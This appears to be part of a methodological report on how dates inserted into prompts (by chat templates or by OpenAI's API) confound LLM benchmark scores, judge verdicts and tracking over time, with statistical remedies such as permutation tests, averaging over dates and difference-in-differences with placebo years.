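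A favourite can also hide a preference for odd numbers. With a limit of 100, the most common favourite was 42, and the controls raised the median ratio from about 1.5 to 2.1. With a limit of 30, the most common favourite was 17, and the controls reduced the ratio from about 2.6 to 1.2.

This preference concerns the numbers a model produces, so it might affect dates the model invents, such as those in made-up customer records. It does not show that a model would answer an unrelated question differently if the prompt said "17 May" instead of "18 May".

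In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed models two numbers between 0 and 999 and asked which they preferred. Each model compared 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question. When one number was odd and the other even, GPT-5 Mini chose the even one 41% of the time, and two Gemini models and a Qwen model chose it 44% to 46% of the time.

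The paper says that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 significantly avoid even numbers, but its table does not mark these results as significant. Only about 100 of the pairs would have contained one odd and one even number, so the win rate for even numbers would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the order of preference were random. One of the random orders that the researchers generated for comparison gave even numbers a win rate of just 39%.

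Other properties of the numbers could also explain a small difference between odd and even numbers. Primes, which are all odd except 2, won 60% to 73% of the time. Raw win rates can also be misleading about the direction of a property's effect. Multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of ordinary comparisons, but when the researchers matched pairs on other properties, being a multiple of 10 raised the win rate by 31% to 35% from a baseline of 50%.

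### An odd-even pattern caused by the examples

A clear odd-even pattern can appear even when the prompt contains no relevant numbers. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) studied in-context learning, where a model is shown solved examples before the question. They varied the number of examples and alternated their labels, always starting with positive. With four examples, the labels are positive, negative, positive, negative. A fifth example adds another positive, so the last label changes and positives outnumber negatives.

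When the labels were "true" and "false", Llama 3 8B's answers depended strongly on whether the number of examples was odd or even. "True" was typically 20 to 55 times as probable as "false" after an even number of examples, but the two were about equally probable after an odd number. With at least ten examples, the model answered "true" to 79% to 91% of the questions when the number was even and 28% to 44% when it was odd.

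The number of examples was not written in the prompt, so the change in the labels probably caused these results, even though a graph of them would look like a strong parity effect. Exactly how the change affects the model is unclear. Models often favour the most recent or most common label, but here an extra "true" at the end made "true" less likely.

Guo and Yuan also put all the positive examples first, so that every prompt ended with a negative label. They found no odd-even pattern in this arrangement, but they tested consecutive numbers of examples only from 5 to 14, and only in two diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. They tested Llama 3 on this arrangement only with even numbers of examples, so they could not have seen an odd-even pattern in that model.

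The grouped test may not have been sensitive enough for iLLaDA, one of the diffusion models. When the labels alternated between "clean" and "toxic", iLLaDA answered "clean" at most 5% of the time with odd numbers and 18% to 99% of the time with even ones. With eight grouped examples, it answered "clean" 1% of the time, so odd numbers could not lower the rate much further.

A date experiment could create the same problem. If a researcher swapped the order of two options every other month, all odd months would have one order and all even months the other. A model that tends to choose the first option would then seem to respond to whether the month is odd or even.

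### Other differences between odd and even dates

Odd and even dates also differ in ways besides parity. US federal elections take place in even years, so a model should predict more campaign spending in 2026 than in 2027. Years ending in 0 are even, and governments often choose them for long-term targets. December and the fourth quarter are also even, so any holiday associations they have would raise or lower the averages for even months and quarters. Horizons of 6 and 12 months are even, but they also equal half a year and a full year.

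More years of data do not separate a month's parity from its season, because December is always month 12. The parity of a horizon is easier to separate from season, because a researcher can give the same deadline an odd or an even horizon by changing the starting date. For example, the end of June is five months from the end of January and four months from the end of February. To test the parity of years, a researcher could use questions unrelated to politics and exclude years ending in 0 or 5. An effect that appears in 2024 and 2028 but not in 2026 would suggest a four-year cycle, such as that of presidential elections, rather than parity.

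A program that combines every day from 1 to 31 with every month also produces dates that do not exist, such as 30 February. Zahran and colleagues removed 20 of these for 2024 to 2026. By the calendar, 17 of the 20 have an odd day, mainly because 31 is odd. If kept, these dates would have taken the top six to eight places for output divergence in Granite on every benchmark. Including them in a test of odd and even days could therefore create a false effect.

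A trend can also look like a parity effect. The even numbers from 1 to 12 average 7, while the odd ones average 6. For the event with a steady 5% chance each month, the correct probabilities average 29.1% over the even horizons and 25.4% over the odd ones. A perfect forecaster would therefore seem to favour even horizons by 3.7 points.

### Fitting a trend and shuffling the labels

To remove the trend, a researcher can fit the average output y for each month or horizon m with a straight line and an alternating term:

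y = a + b × m + c × (−1)ᵐ

The last term adds c for even numbers and subtracts it for odd ones, so the estimated difference between them is 2c. In the 5% example, fitting this formula to the twelve correct probabilities reduces the apparent difference from 3.7 points to 0.02. The remaining 0.02 points come from the slight curve in the probabilities.

The researcher then checks how often an arbitrary division of the months would give a difference at least as large. This means labeling a different set of six months as "even", fitting the formula again, and repeating this for every possible set. The p-value is the share of all these divisions for which c is at least as far from zero as it is for the real division. Swapping the two labels changes only the sign of c, so the real division and its swapped version always count toward this share.

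| Numbers compared | Ways to split them equally | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.002 |

Shuffling also guards against a single unusual month. Suppose December's score is 6 points higher than the other eleven months' scores, which are all equal. Without a trend term, the even months average 1 point more than the odd ones. But every other division also gives a difference of 1 point, because December is always in one of the two groups, so the p-value is 1. The test handles gradual seasonal changes less well, because some shuffled divisions put most of the summer months in one group, which produces large differences and can hide a real parity effect.

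A single test on the twelve months can provide strong evidence, but not if the researcher runs many such tests. Testing months in six models on four tasks takes 24 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, the smallest possible p-value becomes 24 × 2/924 = 0.052, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Longer series, such as horizons from 1 to 24 months, would avoid this limit.

Four quarters cannot establish a parity effect, however large the difference between odd and even quarters. Asking the same question a thousand times per quarter would make each average more precise, but there would still be only six ways to label two quarters odd and two even, which is too few for a significant result in a permutation test. Using three years and shuffling the labels within each year gives 6³ = 216 labelings and lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.009. A significant result would still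 be ambiguous, because the second and fourth quarters are the even ones every year, and any seasonal difference between them and the other two would look the same as a parity effect.

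## How date artefacts confound evaluations and how to control them

A seasonal or upward trend can look like a parity effect. An effect of the date can likewise be mistaken for an improvement in the model, a learned response to a particular year, or a change a company made to its service. These mistakes happen when the date in the prompt varies together with what the researcher is studying.

### Three comparisons that a date can distort

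Suppose a team tests one model in March and a rival in June, using templates that print the current date. The rival scores a point higher, and the team concludes that the rival is better, although the two dates might account for the whole point. Giving both models the same date helps less than expected because the date's effects on the two models don't cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a date moved two models' scores in the same direction only about as often as would happen by chance. A better control is to score both models under several dates and check whether the gap between them is large compared with its variation from date to date.

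The second mistake can occur when a researcher compares a model's behaviour under two stated years. If the model refuses more requests when the prompt gives the year as 2029 instead of 2025, the researcher may conclude without enough evidence that it has learned to be more careful in 2029. Changing one plausible date to another flips a median of 6.6% of benchmark answers, and an unmodified GPT-4.1 scored political candidates differently when the stated year changed, for no known reason. Placebo dates can expose the mistake. If changing 2025 to 2026 or 2027 alters the refusals as much as changing it to 2029, the researcher has no evidence that 2029 is special.

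A date can also mislead someone who tracks a single model over time. Even when the weights, questions and settings stay the same, the template's date advances every day. If the score falls between January and July, users may conclude that the company has changed the model or moved it to cheaper hardware. Repeating July's test with January's date controls for this. With greedy decoding on the same set-up, the old score should return if the date caused the fall. If the score stays low, something else has changed.

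Including the current date in a prompt could also make scores drift steadily. The date moves further from the model's knowledge cutoff over time, so a model that becomes more hesitant as its knowledge ages would seem to get worse even though its weights hadn't changed. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, some scores rose and some fell as the prompt date moved through 2024.

### What evaluation software and papers record

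Repeating a test with its original date requires knowing that date. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation stacks (programs that send a benchmark's questions to a model and score the answers) as they stood on 28 August 2026. By default, none pins the date to a fixed value, and none records the template's date as a field in its results.

Some runs with these programs contain no date. Five of the eleven programs apply the model's chat template by default, including HELM from Stanford and lighteval from Hugging Face. Four apply it only if the user or a configuration file turns it on, so many of their runs have no template date to pin. The remaining two, Arena-Hard-Auto and OpenAI's simple-evals, normally leave the template to the company that hosts the model, and the evaluator cannot see whether the template adds a date.

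Four stacks save the full prompt in optional logs, restricted files or a cache, where a reader might find the date. Some stacks record only when a run took place, which isn't always the date the model received. The Open LLM Leaderboard's saved prompts for Llama 3.2 3B give the current date as 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September. Llama's template uses the July date when it cannot read the clock, which happens with older versions of the library that fills in the template.

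Zahran and colleagues also checked whether published papers report the date their prompts contained. They found 69 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026 that named Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss in the title or abstract. Of these, 16 ran a model whose template inserts the current date and showed signs of having used the template. None of the 16 reports the date.

| Setting | Papers that report it, out of 16 |
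|---|---|
| Type of processor | 13 |
| Temperature or greedy decoding | 10 |
| Limit on output length | 7 |
| Random seeds | 4, of which 2 give the values |
| Version of a software library | 2 |
| Date in the prompt | 0 |

In three cases, the published code can produce prompts with a fixed date in 2025, but the papers don't mention it. The sample is small and covers only models with a date in their template, so we can't use it to estimate how many papers in the field are affected. A paper that doesn't report the date can still be right in its conclusions. Changing the date usually wouldn't erase an improvement of ten points, but it might erase an improvement of one point on a few hundred questions.

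### Verdicts of a model used as a judge

A benchmark score changes only when an answer switches between correct and incorrect, but any difference in wording can change the verdict of a language model used as a judge.

Zahran and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 96 instructions from IFEval. For each of their six models, the judge compared the answer under the baseline date with each of the answers under 10 February and 25 November 2025. They showed it each pair in both orders, without the dates, and counted a winner only if it picked the same answer both times. When the answers were complete and differed, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model. It picked no winner in any of the 12 comparisons between an answer and an exact copy.

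The judge found no differences between identical copies, but this control does not measure how often it would pick a winner between answers that differed for a reason other than the date, such as a new batch size. The 61% to 73% may therefore reflect how often GPT-5.4 picks a winner between any two different texts, rather than an effect specific to dates.

A changed verdict also doesn't mean that one date produces better answers, because reversals in the two directions can largely cancel, as with churn. A leaderboard based on total wins might hardly move, but training data built from the individual verdicts would have different labels. Only the dates that Zahran and colleagues found by searching outside 2024 to 2026 produced a clear preference. With those dates, the judge chose the baseline answer in 83% to 85% of its verdicts on the two Llama models and showed no significant preference on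 the other four models.

Zahran and colleagues found that the outcomes of some safety tests also depend on the date in the prompt.

### Daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o

When a company hosts the model, the date is only one of several things that can change between tests. Tschisgale and Wulff repeatedly asked GPT-4o the same four-option question about batteries and light bulbs, and gave it a quarter of a point for each option it correctly selected or rejected. Its average score was 0.63, and daily and weekly cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the three-hourly average scores.

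To find cycles, the researchers measured how much of the variation occurred at each of 88 frequencies and compared the results with those from 1,000 random reorderings of the same averages. Six frequencies passed the 95% threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None is exactly 24 hours, but Tschisgale and Wulff explain that a daily cycle whose strength varies over the week should produce peaks at about 21 and 28 hours instead.

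These results are weak evidence of cycles. The threshold applies to each frequency separately, so about 4 of the 88 should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass 28% of the time.

Random sampling could also explain almost all of the variance. Sampling alone would give averages of ten answers a variance of about 0.0068, and the published figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069. This leaves roughly 0.0001 for real changes over time, much less than the 0.0014 attributed to the six cycles. Most of the apparent cycles are therefore probably noise.

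If some of the variation is real, a date inserted by the server is an unlikely cause. The date changes only once a day and never repeats, so it has no obvious way to produce a weekly cycle unless the server also inserts the day of the week. Some evidence also suggests that this version of GPT-4o received no date. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, users tested the same version and found only a fixed sentence giving October 2023 as the end of its training data. In *Assistants API > GPT4 & 4o think year is 2023*, developers had to add the current date to the prompt themselves. But these reports are about a year older than Tschisgale and Wulff's data, and OpenAI could have changed its prompts in the meantime.

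Server load is a more plausible explanation because it follows daily and weekly patterns. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that requests to hosted open models were lowest around 6 to 8 a.m. and highest around 3 to 4 p.m. However, Tschisgale and Wulff had no data on whether OpenAI switches to processing that uses less compute when load is high.

Two other studies found little sign of such an effect. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because of lower load, but its average results were similar on all five days tested. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variation in whether answers to the same question were correct, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. These percentages are for single answers, which vary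 more than averages of ten. The GPT-4o cycles would explain about 2% of the variation in single answers, which is still many times more.

A researcher could help separate the two causes by running an open model on the same three-hourly schedule on private hardware. Other users' requests would not affect the hardware, and the researcher could keep the date fixed for half the runs.

### Dates inserted by OpenAI's API

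OpenAI's newer models receive the current date through its API. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date on 15 August 2025 and got the correct answer. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A model can't learn today's date from its training data, so OpenAI's servers had probably supplied it.

A date injected into the prompt is a problem for developers whose tests depend on a particular date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a February 2026 test of a program that schedules events using saved search results. The model had to treat the day of the search as the present, so the developer told four models to behave as though it was 6 February 2026 and asked them for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, and its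 stated reason was that the system message had priority over the developer's instruction.

This test collected only one answer per model, so it cannot show how often the instruction fails. Even when the instruction works, the developer's main objection applies, because the prompt to an OpenAI model still contains two conflicting dates and the test partly measures how the model handles the conflict. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to remove or replace its date.

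Text that a company inserts can also be wrong. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that GPT-5.4's hidden prompt contains the current date and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. One user got the model to describe news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. A model's account of its hidden prompt is not fully reliable, but OpenAI has inserted such text before. In the GPT-4o thread, OpenAI confirmed that it added the cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini to reduce mistakes about recent events, and admitted that it should have documented this.

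OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international time standard. It advises adding a date only if they need a different one, such as the user's local date. The guide supports the developers' account of the problem, but it does not explain how the model receives the UTC date or describe the setting they requested for replacing it.

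Using UTC can also split an evaluation between two dates. In summer, midnight UTC is 5 p.m. in Los Angeles, so the date would change halfway through a two-hour test that starts there at 4 p.m. An outside evaluator can test all models on the same UTC day, record the date and repeat the test on other days. But if nobody can replace the server's date, the test can't be repeated later under the original conditions.

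### Removing, pinning or averaging

A researcher who controls the whole prompt has three main options. The table shows what each one estimates.

| Remedy | What the score estimates | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the date | Accuracy when the prompt has no date | Users may always have a date in their prompts |
| Pin and report one date | Accuracy on that date | Another date might give a different score |
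| Average over many dates | Average accuracy over a chosen range of dates | Each extra date requires another full run |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, without changing the rest, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, saving it with every result and reporting it along with the seed and decoding settings. Some templates, such as Llama's, accept a date as a parameter. For others, a researcher has to edit the template or replace the system prompt. Replacing the system prompt in Granite or Mistral also removes the rest of the default message, so a change in the score might not come from the date.

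Pinning a date makes a result repeatable, but it does not remove the date's effect. We can write the score on date d as

score(d) = average over all dates + deviation on date d

Pinning the date keeps the deviation the same in every run but doesn't remove it. If one laboratory pinned the plausible date that gave gpt-oss 20B its best IFEval score and another pinned the one that gave it its worst, each could reproduce its own score exactly, but the two scores would still differ by 24 points. A developer could also try several dates and report the highest score, so it is better to choose the date before seeing any results.

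Removing the date has a similar limitation, because a prompt without a date is another version of the prompt whose score can be above or below the average. The model will also infer the year from its training data, which could cause errors on questions about recent events.

Averaging results over several dates is the best way to estimate how well a model performs in ordinary use, where the date changes every day. Researchers should draw the dates at random from the whole range of interest. Nine consecutive days would be less useful for the Llama models, because changing the date by one day flipped only about half as many of their answers as changing it to another random date. If researchers publish the list of dates, others can reproduce the averaged result exactly.

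### Date noise and sampling error

Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU scores varied across dates with a standard deviation of 0.78% of their average. For a model with an accuracy of about 65%, that is 0.0078 × 65 = 0.51 points. If dates affect two such models independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.51 = 0.72 points. Averaging each model's scores over nine random dates divides this by √9 = 3, to 0.24 points.

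Benchmark scores also have sampling error, because a different set of similar questions would have given a different score. With n questions and accuracy p, the standard deviation of this error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably used 285 questions, so at 65% accuracy the standard deviation is √(0.65 × 0.35/285) = 2.8 percentage points.

| Source of error | One model (points) | Difference between two models (points) |
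|---|---|---|
| Date, one per model | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Date, average of nine per model | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Choice of 285 questions | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The last figure in the table assumes that both models answer the same questions with the same accuracy, and that only one of them is right on 20% of the questions. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the figure would be 4.0.

Averaging over dates therefore barely improves an estimate of how a model would perform on new questions. If the date affects each question independently, the 2.83-point error already includes date noise, because the formula covers all variation in whether answers are correct. Removing all the date noise would reduce the error only to √(2.83² − 0.51²) = 2.78 points. Testing nine times as many questions on a single date would take the same computing time and reduce the error to 0.94 points.

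The date matters more when the questions stay the same, as when tracking a model over time. Suppose a model's score on these 285 questions falls by one point, or about three questions, from one month to the next. The choice of questions cannot explain the fall, because both tests used the same ones. With one date per month, the fall is 1.4 times the standard deviation that the dates alone would produce, so it could easily be noise. Averaging each monthly score over nine random dates would cut that standard deviation to a third. The same fall would then be more than four times the standard deviation, and the dates would be an unlikely explanation.

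This calculation assumes greedy decoding. With random sampling, the researcher should repeat the test with several seeds as well.

### Testing whether a year changes behaviour

Sometimes a researcher expects a particular year to matter. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on documents saying that free returns end on 1 January 2027, and wants to know whether the model has learned to refuse free returns when the prompt's date is in 2027. As with the political candidates, the shop also has to test the original model with the same years in the prompt.

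A difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the original model from the change in the fine-tuned one:

effect = (F₂₀₂₇ − F₂₀₂₆) − (O₂₀₂₇ − O₂₀₂₆)

F is the percentage of return requests that the fine-tuned model accepts and O is the percentage that the original model accepts. The researcher then repeats the calculation for placebo comparisons, which are pairs of years in which the policy did not change. The table gives invented results in percentage points.

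| Change in the stated year | Fine-tuned model | Original model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2023 to 2024 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 2024 to 2025 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2025 to 2026 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 2026 to 2027 | −18 | −6 | −12 |
| 2027 to 2028 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The fine-tuned model's acceptance rate was 18 points lower in 2027 than in 2026, but the original model's rate also fell by 6 points. The estimated effect of fine-tuning is therefore −12 points. None of the placebo differences is larger than 3 points in either direction, so the 12 points are probably not just a reaction to a new number in the prompt.

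Five placebo comparisons are still too few for a formal test. If the policy had no effect and all six differences were equally likely to be the largest, the 2027 difference would be the largest one time in six (p = 0.17). Reaching p = 0.05 (1/20) would take 19 placebo comparisons. Neighbouring rows also share a year, so an unusual score in 2026 would affect two of them. Using pairs of years that don't overlap would avoid this.

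The researcher should also test several dates in each year. If the only dates are 10 March 2026 and 10 March 2027, the results could reflect those two days rather than the years. With the 0.51-point date noise from the MMLU example, an estimate from four scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Testing nine random dates per year would reduce this to 0.34 points. The days should be the same in each year, so that a difference between January and July cannot be mistaken for a difference between 2026 and 2027.

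The design assumes that, without the new policy, the change of year would have affected both models in the same way. This could be false if fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to any change in the prompt. The placebo comparisons partly check this, because such a model should also show large differences between years in which the policy stayed the same. A stronger control is a third model, fine-tuned on similar documents that do not mention the change in 2027.

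Researchers who test a company's model often cannot access an earlier version. They could instead compare return requests with requests that the policy does not cover, such as questions about delivery. This comparison gives weaker evidence, because the date might affect the two kinds of request differently for reasons unrelated to the policy.

A lack of change in the answers when the prompt's year changes is also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned the 2027 policy might not treat that year as the present. The researcher should include a few questions whose answers must change with the date, such as whether a warranty that ends in December 2026 is still valid. If the model says the warranty is still valid when the prompt is dated March 2027, its unchanged answers about returns do not show that it failed to learn the policy.
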